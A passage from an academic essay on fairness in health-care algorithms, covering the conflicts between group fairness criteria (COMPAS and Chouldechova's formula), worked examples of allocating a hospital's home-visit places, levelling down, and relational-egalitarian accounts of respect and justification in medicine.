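The group criteria can also conflict with one another. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly classed Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as White defendants. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how both could be right, using a formula that holds for any group:

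FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group with the condition (need, in the hospital's case), PPV is precision, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The formula comes from counting correct and false flags. In a group of N people, pN are in need, and the algorithm flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the number of people not in need, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate.

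In the example of 2,000 patients, precision is 75% and the false negative rate is 25% in both groups, but 20% of X and 40% of Y are in need:

- X: 0.2/0.8 × 0.25/0.75 × 0.75 = 0.0625
- Y: 0.4/0.6 × 0.25/0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.167

The hospital wrongly flags 50 of the 800 people not in need in X, a false positive rate of 6.25%, and 100 of the 600 in Y, a rate of about 16.7%. To bring Y's rate down to 6.25%, it could allow only about 37 false flags there. If it still found 300 of the 400 people in need in Y, a flag would be right 89% of the time in Y and 75% in X. If it instead kept flags in Y right 75% of the time, it would find only about 112 of the 400.

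The conflict disappears if need is equally common in both groups or, as *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes, if the algorithm produces no false positives. Neither was true of COMPAS. Chouldechova, in an earlier version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), gives reoffending rates of 51% for Black and 39% for White defendants, with false positive rates of 45% and 23% and false negative rates of 28% and 48%. The formula then gives precisions of about 62% and 59%, so the labels were about equally reliable for both groups.

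The result rules out a particular combination of criteria. Precision and sensitivity can still be equal, as they are in the hospital example, and these may be the two that matter most when a flag brings a benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Ben Green and Lily Hu's objection that concluding fairness is impossible would be "mistaking the map for the territory". There is a dilemma only if fairness requires all the conflicting criteria. The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks it requires only calibration, because otherwise the same score would be different evidence about members of different groups. Hu replies that scores calibrated for men and women won't be calibrated for every other group to which those people belong unless the scores are perfect. A hospital with a distributive principle can instead choose among the criteria by asking which errors deprive people of what counts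 under the principle.

### Sharing out 240 places

Suppose the hospital now has only 240 places, still with 200 flagged patients in X and 400 in Y. The flag is all it knows about them, so it divides the places between the groups and draws lots among the flagged patients in each. On average, three-quarters of the places will go to people in need, however the hospital divides them.

| Places for X and Y | People in need served | Share of those in need reached in X | Share of those in need reached in Y | Share of X still in need | Share of Y still in need |
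|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 120 | 180 | 45% | 22.5% | 11% | 31% |
| 80 and 160 | 180 | 30% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| 0 and 240 | 180 | 0% | 45% | 20% | 22% |

If a visit does the same amount of good for everyone in need, someone maximising total benefit has no preference among these divisions. A prioritarian has no preference either, unless people in need are worse off in one group than in the other. If they are worse off in Y, each place moved there does more good by prioritarian standards.

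Equal chances for equal need means giving 80 places to X and 160 to Y, which is also the average result of a single lottery among all 600 flagged patients. The even split gives a person in need in X twice the chance of one in Y. Only equal allocation supports that split, because 12% of each group get a place. But Rajkomar and colleagues recommended equal allocation for cases in which the records hide a neglected group's need, and here it would take places from the group with more recorded need. They also allow adjusting for need, and if the hospital does so, equal allocation favours 80 and 160 too.

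The sufficientarian's answer depends on whom she compares. If a visit gives a person in need enough, and everyone not in need already has enough, each division brings 180 people up to the threshold, so a simple headcount can't distinguish between the divisions. The group test from approximate justice can. If we apply it to everyone in X and Y, it favours giving all 240 places to Y, and even then a slightly larger share of Y remains below the threshold. If we apply it only to people in need, it favours giving 80 places to X and 160 to Y. Hertweck and colleagues intend their tests for "equally deserving" people, so whether 80 of the places go to X or Y depends on whom the hospital counts as equally deserving.

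Maximin gives a clear answer if we apply it to groups and measure harm as the share of people in need whom the hospital misses. It doesn't help if we apply it to individuals, because every division leaves somebody in need without a place. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, prove that when the number of places is fixed, minimizing harm to the worst-off group leads to equal harm across groups. If one group were doing better, the hospital could move places from it to the worst-off group until the harm was equal. An even split misses 77.5% of people in need in Y. Giving Y 160 places and the other group 80 misses 70% in each, and no other division gets the worse-off group's figure below that.

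### Levelling down

The hospital could also equalise sensitivity by giving 60 places to X, 120 to Y and leaving 60 empty. It would reach 22.5% of people in need in each group, but only 135 people instead of 180. X would have 60 fewer places than under the even split, and Y would have the same number.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that common methods for making algorithms fair tend to level down in this way. They imagine a model that predicts lung cancer but misses more cases among Black patients than among White patients. Its developers first flag more Black patients with borderline scores, accepting some unnecessary scans to catch more cancers. Eventually, flagging more would cause too many false alarms, but a gap remains. The developers can close it by moving some White patients from "high risk" to "low risk". This leaves more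 White patients with undiagnosed cancer and helps no Black patients.

Developers rarely intend this. Their software searches for the most accurate model that has equal rates, and changing borderline cases in both groups reduces accuracy less than changing clearer cases in one. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. In each, the gap between men and women narrowed partly because results for the better-off group got worse. They acknowledge that some of those losses may have been necessary for the other group's gains. They also cite computer vision research by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods reduced average sensitivity for every group, which is much harder to excuse. In a system already in use, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*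 (2025) found a similar problem. Meta built the system to comply with a legal settlement, and it reduced disparities on the agreed measures but raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer advertisements for opportunities.

A strict egalitarian can reply that equality is good in itself, so the hospital with 60 empty places is better in at least one respect. But most egalitarians also care about welfare and can agree that this hospital is worse overall. Mittelstadt and colleagues raise a similar objection to Kuppler and colleagues' case for equal errors, which they say ignores the harm of adding errors for the group that had fewer. This objection seems decisive in cancer screening.

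A better reply is that when a good is scarce, one group can't have more unless another has less. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this for some goods but not for accuracy in cancer screening, since finding one patient's tumour needn't prevent anyone from finding another's. Goethals and colleagues point out that follow-up appointments may be limited. Moving from the even split to 80 places for X and 160 for Y means that 30 fewer people in need in X get visits and 30 more in Y do. This is redistribution, whereas leaving places empty would be levelling down. The levelling-down objection is therefore strong against making diagnosis less accurate and much weaker against dividing a fixed number of places more equally.

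People sometimes level down as a protest. Officials in Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing all marriage licences until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could likewise make a model worse for the advantaged group so that nobody would deploy it until it worked for everyone. This could be justified as a temporary tactic, but a toolkit that levels down unnoticed doesn't pressure anyone to improve the model.

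Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with a minimum rate for every group, such as a minimum sensitivity. Making one group worse off then doesn't help an algorithm pass the test. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, lets developers set such minimums, and an example in its documentation requires at least 70% sensitivity for every group on a set of skin images. In the hospital, a minimum of 25% would use 200 places and leave 40 to allocate on other grounds. A minimum of 30% would use all 240, in the 80 and 160 split. A minimum of 50% would take about 400, so the hospital would need more places.

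Somebody still has to justify the minimum, and large gaps can remain above it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes keeping an equality criterion but giving each group a baseline that it may not be pushed below for the sake of equality. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, go further and defend models that work better for traditionally disadvantaged patients. They concede that such a model's decisions may be unfair, but deny that those decisions are the right thing to judge. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* calls for ethical scrutiny of gaps even when they favour disadvantaged patients, though it doesn't give all gaps the same weight.

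### Unequal starting points

Dividing the places 80 and 160 gives people in need equal chances, but Y still ends up with twice the share of people in need. Giving Y every place nearly equalises the groups' outcomes but leaves X with none. Boehmer and Kreisel (2026) study this conflict between equal treatment and equal outcomes in *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*. One of their examples is ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that runs mobile health programmes for new mothers and can make only a limited number of extra calls each week. It prioritises the mothers who engage least, who are often from marginalised communities, because it wants engagement to be equal across groups afterwards.

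In the standard theory of fair division, an allocation is fair if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. Since some goods can't be split, a common relaxation ignores one item in the other person's share. There is always a way to divide all the goods that meets this relaxed standard. Boehmer and Kreisel add each person's starting level to the comparison and show that there may then be no such division.

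Suppose four identical treatment sessions must be divided between two patients, P and Q. P starts at a level of 1 and gains 3 from each session, while Q starts at 10 and gains 10. If Q gets even one session, P needs the other three to have no complaint. Q then reaches 20 but values P's three sessions at 10 each, so even ignoring one of them, Q puts P's position at 21 and has a complaint. Giving all four to P only makes Q's complaint stronger, so no division leaves both patients without a complaint. Deciding whether a fair division exists is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for all large cases.

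Boehmer and Kreisel therefore propose a weaker standard that people can always meet. Before Q compares shares, P sets aside whatever she needs to catch up with Q's starting level, judged by what the sessions are worth to her. Three sessions take her from 1 to exactly 10, so Q can't complain about them, and giving her three and Q one is fair. In their procedure, the people who start lowest take turns choosing, and others join once everyone already choosing has reached their level. Someone maximising total benefit would reject the result, because P gains 9 from three sessions that would have brought Q 30. A hospital would also need to know everyone's starting level on a common scale, and its records may measure that as badly as they measure need.

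### Effects on health

Most of these tests, as hospitals would apply them, count flags or places, but a place may help some patients more than others. Suppose the hospital gives 80 places to X and 160 to Y. Among the people in need whom the visits reach, they keep half out of hospital in X but only a quarter in Y, perhaps because fewer people in Y can afford the medicines that the nurse recommends. The programme then helps 15% of people in need in X and 7.5% in Y, although sensitivity is equal. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) proves that equal precision always coincides with a fairness test based on consequences only if decisions have equal consequences in both groups.

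Rajkomar and colleagues give several reasons why consequences differ. A treatment may work less well for a group that researchers have rarely studied. Staff who know that a model is weak for some patients may watch them more closely and make up for its errors. Staff may also start to ignore alerts about a group if the hospital lowers that group's threshold to equalise sensitivity. Some patients never get a score. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 23 studies, notes that a model can perform equally well for every group and still widen inequality if only well-resourced academic centres have it.

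To detect such effects, a hospital has to follow what happens to patients. Rajkomar and colleagues suggest formal trials, including a design in which sites start using a model at different times, so researchers can compare patients' health at sites that already use it and sites that don't yet.

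## Relational equality and what it asks of health care

Relational egalitarians begin with questions such as whether hospital staff looked down on the people they turned away for home visits, and whether those people could make anyone explain the decision. A hospital can find out whom the visits helped by tracking its patients' health, but it can't answer these questions that way. Anderson (1999) gives the best-known statement of the relational view in *What Is the Point of Equality?* She argues that two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the other can accept, and when both take mutual consultation and recognition for granted.

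Anderson draws on the history of egalitarian movements, whose opponents defended a ranking of people in which superiors could command, exclude and despise inferiors. Disabled campaigners, for example, have fought against inaccessible buildings and demeaning stereotypes, and giving them money would remove neither. Samuel Scheffler, another leading relational egalitarian, also starts from the ideal of a society of equals and works out its implications for distribution. The philosopher Brian Berkey explains in *Relational Egalitarianism and the Grounds of Entitlements to Health Care* that Scheffler allows other values to help determine who should get what.

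Relational egalitarians care about shares of goods because people may need them to live as equals. Under what Anderson calls democratic equality, every citizen has lifelong access to the capabilities needed to escape oppression and take part in society as an equal. A capability, in the economist Amartya Sen's sense, is something a person is really able to do or be. Anderson lists medical care with food, shelter and clothing among the things people need to function as human beings. Her standard is that everyone has enough to stand as an equal, which doesn't require everyone to have the same. In the United States, for example, a person needs to read English but doesn't need a second language. Some people need more resources to reach the standard, such as a wheelchair and an adapted van for someone who can't walk. Law-abiding citizens keep this access even if they make bad choices.

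"Relational" has other meanings in ethics. Philosophers who write about relational autonomy hold that people develop and keep the ability to run their own lives through their relationships. Care ethicists start from the needs of particular people and the responsibilities of those who look after them. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane bases her relational ethics for algorithms on the idea that we can't understand people apart from their relations and circumstances. She wants designers to begin with the people a system is most likely to harm. Relational egalitarians can accept much of this, but none of it is the same as equality of standing. For example, a nurse may care tenderly for patients she regards as her inferiors.

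### Anderson's case against luck egalitarianism

Anderson developed her view in opposition to luck egalitarianism. Her argument against it has five premises:

1. A theory of equality must express equal respect and concern for every citizen.
2. Luck egalitarians leave people to bear the results of their own choices, even catastrophic ones, which shows a lack of concern.
3. If luck egalitarians make an exception to protect imprudent people, their reason is that such people are too foolish to protect themselves, which shows a lack of respect.
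4. They help people who have had pure bad luck on the grounds that those people's abilities or lives are inferior, which expresses pity.
5. To tell bad luck from bad choices, officials must judge how responsibly each person has lived, which is intrusive and demeaning.

She concludes that luck egalitarians fail to treat citizens as equals.

Anderson's main example of abandonment is an uninsured driver who causes a crash by making an illegal turn and is on a respirator when a court finds him at fault. On the strictest luck egalitarian view, which she attributes to Eric Rakowski, he has no claim of justice to further treatment. Knight, in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism*, replies that none of the philosophers Anderson criticises would really abandon him. Ronald Dworkin supports a tax-funded health service, and even Rakowski says there may be good paternalistic reasons for making people insure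 themselves. But Knight concedes that in such cases luck egalitarianism "gives way to urgent need". Need is a reason to treat the driver that has nothing to do with luck, so Anderson seems right that luck egalitarianism can't be a complete account of justice in health care.

The political theorist Amy Gutmann suggested to Anderson that luck egalitarians could say some fates are so awful that nobody deserves them. Anderson accepts the spirit of this but thinks what a person loses matters as well as how much she suffers. Suppose a negligent driver kills her own son and injures her leg. Losing her son may hurt her far more than going without leg surgery. Yet society owes her the surgery and no compensation for her grief. This is hard to explain if justice is about people's overall welfare.

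Knight has a good answer to the charge of paternalism, and it doesn't require calling anyone foolish. If some people don't insure themselves, their humane neighbours will feel obliged to pay for their treatment, so it is fair to make everyone contribute in advance. However, Knight would also let the state bill negligent patients who can afford to pay, and he sees no need to treat negligent and prudent patients equally when both need care.

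A hospital could follow that advice only by judging its patients' conduct. Anderson describes a man with lung cancer who started smoking as a soldier. Officials would have to decide whether he should have resisted, given the stress of combat and the example of his comrades, and whether he had a fair chance to quit after the war. Patients would also have a reason to present themselves as helpless. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff made the related point that people claiming benefits may have to reveal facts they find shameful, such as their lack of talent, and that this can lower their standing even if the claim succeeds.

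To show how compensation can insult people, Anderson imagines letters from a "State Equality Board". The board tells disabled people that their lives are less worth living than normal people's, tells the ugly that nobody wants to be their friend, and offers both groups money. She thinks keeping the reasons secret wouldn't help, because the reasons themselves are disrespectful. She distinguishes compassion, which responds to suffering, from pity, which responds to someone being worse off than oneself.

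Knight answers that luck gives the helpers no grounds for feeling superior, since they could easily have been the unlucky ones. Christiano (1999) also argues that luck egalitarians need not accept Anderson's description of them. Knight reports that Anderson later narrowed the charge to cases where the state compensates people for qualities that others find repugnant or pathetic, or makes them prove they are not to blame. The general charge of pity looks weak in ordinary medicine, because a doctor who prescribes insulin expresses no opinion about the worth of a diabetic's life. The objection to making people prove their innocence is much stronger, and it would apply to any score that lowered the priority of smokers or drinkers.

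Luck egalitarianism can object to some inequalities that Anderson's theory allows. Knight objects that once everyone has the social minimum, Anderson has no complaint about unchosen inequalities above it. Many would call it unfair for one person to live twenty years longer than another because of better genes, even if both take part in society as equals. Voorhoeve therefore treats the two views as complementary, holding both that inequality from unchosen luck is unfair and that inequality is bad when it undermines people's status as equal citizens.

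### Three relational wrongs

Relational egalitarians emphasise status, power and respect, as Carter (2025), in *On the Quality of Relational Justice*, notes. In a later work that Berkey quotes, Anderson describes hierarchies of standing, command and esteem. These correspond roughly to three wrongs that a health service can commit:

- It can rank people as inferiors by giving their interests less weight because of who they are. A hospital does this if it routinely finds beds faster for patients with influential friends, even if it never adopted such a policy.
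- It can subject people to unaccountable power, deciding what happens to them without having to give reasons or answer a challenge. An insurer that may stop paying at any time without explanation has this power even over patients whose treatment it still covers.
- It can express contempt or disregard, treating people in a way that conveys that they are worth less than others or don't matter.

Clinicians can treat some patients first without regarding the others as inferior. A nurse who sees a stroke patient before someone with a sprained ankle is comparing how urgent their needs are, and can regard both people as equally important.

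The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman's account of demeaning treatment helps to identify contempt. In her sense, to demean people is to treat them as having lower moral worth, from a position of enough power or status to put them down. Whether an act demeans people depends on its meaning in a particular society, given that society's history, and not on what anyone intended or felt. Suppose a hospital divides patients between two identical waiting rooms with identical waiting times. Dividing them by surname demeans nobody, but dividing them by race in a country with a history of segregation demeans Black patients.

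Serious disadvantage can also arise without anyone's contempt. Iris Marion Young used the term "structural injustice" for cases where the ordinary working of institutions exposes large groups to domination or deprivation while giving others more opportunities. In her example, a single mother named Sandy has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. She spends her savings on a car to get to work, and then can't pay the deposit on a new flat. The developer, the landlords and the employer may all have obeyed the law and behaved decently, but she faces homelessness. Young thought everyone who takes part in such processes shares a responsibility to change them, even if nobody is to blame.

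Illness can have similar origins. *Health Inequalities and Relational Egalitarianism* (Kelleher, 2015) cites work by the epidemiologist Nancy Krieger that links African Americans' higher risk of high blood pressure to segregated housing and jobs, toxic substances and discrimination. A clinic could measure every patient's blood pressure accurately and treat each patient politely without changing the conditions that made some of them ill.

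### Health care, health gaps and policy

In a 2015 paper, Kristin Voigt and Gry Wester examined what relational equality implies for health. They considered health care, inequalities in health, and health policy, according to the University of Bergen's *How should we understand equality in health?*. Berkey notes that they describe a person's entitlement to health care as depending on what she needs to stand in equal relations with her fellow citizens. An artificial leg that lets someone work and go out in public clearly meets this standard, but it is less clear whether a drug that adds a few comfortable weeks at the end of life does.

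Anderson judges a health inequality by whether it reflects, embodies or causes inequality of authority, status or standing. If poor families have more lung disease because a factory owner could ignore their complaints about smoke, the gap reflects unequal power. If one group has more of a disease because of a gene that no one could have known was harmful, the gap may not be unjust, unless others then shun the group or deny it care. The University of Bergen mentions discontinuities between the relational account and current discussion of health equity. This test is probably one of them, since people commonly measure progress towards health equity by how far gaps shrink, whatever caused them.

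Relational egalitarians also judge a health policy by how it treats people in achieving its results. A campaign against obesity might lower average weight while encouraging the public to despise fat people. Someone who judged the campaign by years of healthy life would include the harm that stigma does to health, but a relational egalitarian would object to the contempt even if it harmed nobody's health.

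Kelleher distinguishes three views called relational egalitarianism, and he thinks they can be combined. On the equal treatment view of Thomas Pogge and Thomas Nagel, what we owe to sick people depends largely on our part in making them sick. Pogge thinks a driver who has injured a child should give her his rare blood, even if the same amount could save two other children. Likewise, a society must help its members equally and put equal obstacles in their way. If its traffic signals work only for people who can see, it can make up for this by providing free guide dogs. But justice does not require it to correct natural disadvantages it did not cause. Pogge imagines a man in a harsh land whose metabolism is so fast that five neighbours must each work an extra hour a day to help feed him. Pogge says they ought to do this out of humanity, but that the man has no right to it.

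Ronald Dworkin and Richard Miller defend equal concern instead. Miller argues that citizens rely on one another to obey laws they dislike, and sometimes to risk their lives for the country, so they owe one another concern for their needs, whatever caused those needs. Kelleher illustrates the idea with a case of Nagel's. A parent with one disabled child and one healthy child can move to a city where the disabled child can get treatment, or to a suburb where the healthy child would gain more. A parent who chooses the city may love both children equally and think the disabled child's needs come first. The choice looks like priority for the worse off, but the parent treats the children equally by caring equally about them, not by making their lives turn out equally well.

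Anderson and Scheffler hold the remaining view, social egalitarianism. Kelleher finds it attractive but doubts that much about health follows from it. A society might remove all the stigma attached to a disability without paying to prevent or treat it, and it isn't obvious that equal standing would require anything more. He thinks Anderson has yet to show how equal standing gives people a claim to health.

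Kelleher applies all three views to tooth decay among the children of Latino farmworkers in California, using research by Sarah Horton and Judith Barker. Around Mendota, in an area of about 800,000 people, only five dentists accepted children under five insured by the state's dental programme. The programme's low fees and frequent refusals to pay also encouraged dentists to pull diseased teeth instead of repairing them. The immediate causes of the decay were bottle-feeding and sugary food, and mothers working in the fields had to let others bottle-feed their babies. So it is hard to say that society injured the children and owes them damages. Equal treatment still supports a fairer share of resources for their families. Equal concern adds a duty to treat the children's pain, and social egalitarians can point to the lifelong stigma of missing teeth.

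Straight, attractive teeth are a harder case, because paying for them could entrench the prejudice against people without them. Anderson later accepted that the state might fund plastic surgery for people whose looks attract stigma, if prejudice proves too hard to change. In her revised letter, the state blames society for the stigma and offers surgery as a way to escape it. The patient might receive the same operation under either letter, so the example shows how the reason for a benefit can matter to relational egalitarians.

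The dissertation *What is the Point of Health Care?* argues for the relational view in a different way, by emphasising that vaccination programmes produce herd immunity, a benefit that people create together and that doesn't fit well into a list of what each individual has. This shows that health care is a joint enterprise, but a distributive theorist can still count each person's lower risk of infection and ask who remains unprotected.

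Relational equality gives less guidance when several patients all need the same scarce treatment. It rules out some grounds for choosing between them, such as social rank, and supports a procedure that patients can question. It doesn't tell a doctor whether to choose a patient who would gain twenty years over a younger one who would gain twelve. Work on setting priorities still relies heavily on distributive principles for such choices. Uppsala University's *Measuring need, not ranking suffering* (2025) reports an argument by Niklas Juth and colleagues that giving priority to severe illness needs a clearer moral basis, with egalitarianism and prioritarianism as the main candidates. Egalitarianism is "relational" in that discussion only because it compares one patient's condition with another's. *Should relational effects be considered in health care priority setting?* (2023) uses the term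 in another sense, to refer to the indirect effects of treating one patient on other people.

### Disrespect in care

The relational view has more definite implications for how staff treat patients. Entwistle, Cribb and Mitchell (2023), in *Tackling disrespect in health care*, define disrespect as a failure to recognise and respond appropriately to someone's fundamental human equality. They describe patients recovering from a hip fracture or stroke who felt invisible while staff talked over them. Staff moved some of these patients early in the morning to a room that nurses called a "holding pen", then sent them to another institution late at night, telling them little about where they were going.

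Health services often equate respect with informing patients and letting them choose a treatment. Entwistle and colleagues think this misses a great deal, because many patients who suffer disrespect aren't making a choice at the time and may be unable to make one. In one of their examples, a woman in a short hospital gown sits alone in a corridor, waiting for a scan. A member of staff changes the notices on the cubicle doors and ignores her. She has lost no treatment or option, but the gown and the corridor have already put her in a weaker position, and the silence may suggest that she doesn't merit ordinary human attention. A greeting or a less exposed place to wait would have helped.

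In another example, a nurse scolds a woman with diabetes for gaining weight and repeats the warnings about heart attacks and amputations. The information is correct, and giving it is part of the nurse's job. But the nurse is disrespectful in assuming that the patient hasn't understood or tried, without asking what makes a better diet difficult for her. Entwistle and colleagues accept that doctors and nurses have some authority because they know more about medicine, but object when staff treat that difference as a difference in human worth.

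Entwistle and colleagues use the philosopher Regina Rini's account of microaggressions, minor insults or indignities connected with a person's membership of an oppressed group. The victim often can't tell whether the insult was deliberate, and worrying about it is itself a burden. Each insult is easy to dismiss on its own, but Rini compares the effect of many to an attack by a swarm of bees, any one of which a person could cope with. A nurse who uses a demeaning word out of habit can therefore contribute to a serious wrong without intending to, much as Hellman's account would suggest.

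All of this is difficult to measure. Entwistle and colleagues suggest asking patients and their families, especially those in groups that often face discrimination, whether staff treated them as equals. They acknowledge that relying on people's experiences isn't simple. One patient may take offence at an innocent remark, and another may be so used to condescension that she doesn't report it. Large differences in access or outcomes can help show where to look, so a hospital with relational aims still needs distributive data. It also needs enough staff, since exhausted people find it harder to be considerate.

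### The claims of a person in pain

Berkey raises the most serious difficulty for relational theories of health care. He imagines Valerie, whose condition occasionally flares up and makes it painful to walk more than a short distance. She can still go wherever she wants and do her job, nobody treats her differently, and her self-respect is intact. Most people would say that she is entitled to treatment if it is affordable and there is nothing more urgent to pay for. Berkey agrees and asks what explains this entitlement.

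If Valerie's condition were incurable, she could still live as an equal among her fellow citizens, and it would be absurd to say that no one with untreatable pain can. So she doesn't need treatment to have equal relations. A relational egalitarian can reply that once a treatment exists, denying it to her would express the view that she is inferior, and that this would damage her relations with others.

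Berkey accepts that a refusal might well have this effect. But it would do so because the community was ignoring pain that it could relieve and that she had good reason to want relieved. If she had no independent complaint about the refusal, it would be hard to see why it insulted her. Her interest in avoiding pain explains why the refusal is wrong, and that wrong explains the damage to social relations. Relational egalitarians who derive every claim of justice from equal relations reverse this order of explanation.

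They might answer, following Scheffler, that relating to people as equals includes giving equal weight to their interests, so Valerie's pain would matter from the start. Berkey finds this claim plausible but thinks the pain itself is a more natural explanation. Equal weight also explains only why her pain should count as much as anyone else's. A community could meet that requirement by ignoring everyone's pain equally, and to explain what is wrong with such a community, we have to say that pain matters.

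Another possible answer is that Valerie's claim is real but isn't a claim of justice. Pogge says this about the man with the fast metabolism, and Anderson herself recognises humanitarian duties to relieve disease that we owe to people as human beings. This would keep the relational theory of justice intact, but Valerie could then only appeal to her neighbours' humanity, not demand treatment as her right. She would depend on other people's goodwill, which is one of the things relational egalitarians most want to abolish.

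Relational egalitarians could also accept the awkward explanation because distributive theories have worse problems. Berkey allows for this but prefers to count both equal relations and interests such as avoiding pain as basic concerns of justice. Everyone would be entitled to enough health care for a pleasant and satisfying life, and for social relations, enough would mean equality. Kelleher comes close to this view when he admits that ordinary benevolence may be among the strongest reasons to treat the farmworkers' children.

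Berkey objects only to theories that ground all of justice in social relations, so his objection doesn't apply to this mixed view. A hospital can hold that Valerie's pain gives her a claim to treatment and that it also owes her courtesy and an explanation if it turns her down. Berkey doesn't work out how to weigh the two concerns when a hospital could relieve more pain by giving its patients less say.

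## Relational tests for algorithms in health care

Philosophers who apply relational equality to algorithms also often take a mixed view, on which both equal relations and fair shares matter. Giovanola and Tiribelli develop such a view for medicine. They criticize designers and researchers for reducing fairness in medical algorithms to the absence of bias, and for treating bias mainly as something that gives one group a smaller share of care. On that approach, a team that has removed the biases in its data, its model and the way clinicians use the model has nothing more to do to make the algorithm fair.

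Giovanola and Tiribelli give the example of an American insurer that could delete race and every other sensitive trait from its algorithm but keep smoking, which looks like a neutral predictor of medical costs. Smoking is especially common among Americans who live in harsh conditions and already struggle to get care. Even if the algorithm predicts their costs accurately, the insurer may therefore use it to raise their premiums, or to put them at the bottom of the list for a subsidised programme, on the grounds that they chose their illness.

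### Opportunity, the worst off and a right to reasons

Giovanola and Tiribelli's own account of fairness has three parts. Two are distributive and come from Rawls: fair equality of opportunity, which they interpret as requiring real chances of care whatever a person's social position, and the difference principle, which directs attention to the least advantaged. The third, an equal right to justification, is relational. It comes from the political philosopher Rainer Forst, who holds that no "relations should exist that cannot be adequately justified towards those involved". For Forst, this is a question of who has the power to decide what. A patient could get the right treatment and still have a complaint if the people who chose it did not have to justify their choice to her.

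All three parts rest on respect, which Giovanola and Tiribelli divide into two kinds. Respect for persons as persons is the same for everyone, and one version of it requires us to treat people as "opaque", without assessing their merits. Respect for particular individuals means responding to each person's aims, attachments and circumstances. The two kinds conflict in a hospital, because it can't respond to a patient's circumstances without finding out about them. Giovanola and Tiribelli propose to resolve this by giving the patient a say in how the system describes her.

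One proposal is to keep sensitive traits such as age, sex and race in the system and use them to identify patients who may need extra help. Patients would get the help only if they asked for it. Suppose patients can apply for a programme only online, and one 80-year-old needs help with the form while another does not. Ignoring age could leave the first without help, but treating everybody over 75 as vulnerable would insult the second. The system should also show patients their profile and the reasons for it, so that they can correct it.

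The right to justification covers the inputs and the process as well as the result. A patient needs to know which facts about her were used and which correlations led from them to her profile, but the company doesn't have to publish its code. This knowledge would let her contest the decision and would help protect her against what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls epistemic injustice, such as giving someone's word too little weight because of prejudice. Giovanola and Tiribelli want designers to make their systems intelligible to patients. They want policymakers to support patients who contest a result and to prohibit systems that can't meet a request for justification.

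That prohibition is severe, since it could keep a hospital from using a model that finds more cancers than any doctor if nobody can explain how the model works. Giovanola and Tiribelli don't rank the right to justification against the two distributive principles, so it is unclear whether they would accept that result. Their use of the difference principle is easier to defend. Rawls didn't design it for choosing between patients, but they apply it mostly to the support around a decision, such as help with an application. Giving disadvantaged people more of that support need not deprive anyone else of treatment.

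### Allocative and representational harm

Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, also concludes that fairness needs both ideals, but starts from the distinction between allocative and representational harms. When a job-search site makes men more visible to employers than women, the harm is allocative. Kong counts a harm as representational if the system reinforces a group's subordinate position, whether or not anyone loses a good, and discusses four forms:

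- Stereotyping, as when software translates "She is a doctor" into Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, and back into English as "He is a doctor".
- Demeaning, as when Korean language models wrote murder stories about a Pakistani and a Canadian and consistently made the Pakistani the culprit.
- Erasing, as when face recognition software performs poorly on Black women.
- Reifying, which means treating social categories as fixed by nature. Airport body scanners that allow only for male and female bodies often set off alarms for non-binary travellers.

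A stereotype can be harmful even when it is statistically accurate. Most chief executives are men, but Kong thinks software that depicts chief executives only as men still strengthens the expectation that men hold power.

Kong argues that a distributive theorist can't deal with all this by distributing respect equally, because esteem and standing are relations between people and can't be divided into shares. Kong adds that the reason for giving everyone equal respect is that people are moral equals, which is the relational principle itself. The second argument is more convincing than the first, since we can sensibly say that one group gets less respect than another. But a distributive theorist could more simply count the misery and lost opportunities that stereotypes cause, without treating respect as a good. She would then condemn most of Kong's examples, and would disagree with Kong only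 about portrayals that leave nobody worse off.

In medicine, distributive and relational harms often occur together. A program that misses melanomas on dark skin harms patients' health, and on Kong's account it also treats light skin as the normal case. Better accuracy would greatly reduce both harms. It would not help with a program that writes patients' notes and describes one group as "difficult" more often than others, if doctors ignore the word and treat everyone alike.

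### Risk scores before trial

Kong's account leaves open what a relational egalitarian should do to a score. Zhang's *Affirmative Algorithms* (2022) addresses that question for the scores that help American judges decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. Zhang judges these scores by how they affect the capabilities that Anderson thinks people need to live as equals. Detention can damage defendants' health, make them lose their job and in practice keep them from voting, and it carries a stigma even if they are never convicted. Each further detention also weakens the families and networks through which residents find work in neighbourhoods where many people are already in jail, and these neighbourhoods are disproportionately Black.

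Zhang concludes that equal accuracy is not enough for relational equality. COMPAS was right about 60% of the time for both Black and White defendants, but their false positive rates differed. Zhang calls such a gap concentrating injustice. Even if the false positive rate were 20% for both groups, a wrongful detention would do more damage in a community that had already lost many of its members to jail. Zhang calls this compounding injustice.

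Zhang proposes lowering the scores of Black defendants somewhat so that courts release more of them. The scores would become less accurate for Black defendants than for White ones but fairer by this standard, so equal accuracy is not necessary for fairness either. Zhang would do this even if the arrest data were free of police bias and courts could foresee which defendants would commit a minor crime. Zhang would stop at the point where the additional crime made people unsafe, because safety is also one of the capabilities they need. The argument is philosophical and depends on Anderson's theory and on the evidence that detention does more harm in some communities than in others.

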